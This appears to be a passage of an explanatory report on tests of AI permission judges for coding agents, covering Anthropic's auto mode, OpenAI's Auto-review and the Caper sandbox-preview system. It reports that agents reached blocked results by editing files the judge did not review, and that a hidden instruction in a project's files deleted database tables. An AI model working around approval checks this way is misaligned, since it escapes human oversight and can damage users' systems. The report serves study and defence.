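Auto mode did much worse in the first independent test, which focused on vague requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for managing computer systems. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left the exact targets or the acceptable level of risk unclear. The agents took 253 actions that changed something.

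The judge checked 160 of these actions, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. The other 93 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Including them raised the miss rate to 81.0%. When their usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly, which the judge did not check.

Ji and colleagues note that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases in which the limits of the user's permission were unclear. The test dates from April 2026, before the changes that followed Apollo's attacks. Still, the result suggests that the judge's typical mistake, reading too much into a request, becomes far more common when requests are vague.

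A different problem arises when a command doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to run `make migrate`, a project's own command for updating its database. The project's files contain a hidden instruction that also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, which matched the user's request.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gives the judge a short report of what changed before it rules. In this case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the judge blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the command that updated the database.

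The researchers tested both approaches inside Claude Code. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm.

| Test | Auto mode's judge | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| 682 coding tasks from SABER | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| 102 tasks with harm hidden in a tool | 62.7% | 6.9% |

Both rows used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, so they test auto mode's rules and inputs but not the Claude models that normally apply them. With no approval, the figures were 19.7% and 71.6%. Those runs used different agent software, so the small improvement under auto mode is uncertain.

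Caper also blocked fewer harmless tasks than auto mode. Each task with a hidden danger had a matching task with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked 2.0% of these harmless versions, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. Its main limitation is that it can undo only changes inside the sealed copy. It has to cut the command off from the network because a password, for example, can't be recalled once it has left the machine.

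### The limits that the companies state

Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI describes Auto-review as an addition to good sandboxes and monitoring, and warns that it can make mistakes, especially under attack.

Later in August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about an outside researcher who had got past auto mode in small trials. Both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and keeping passwords and access keys out of their reach.
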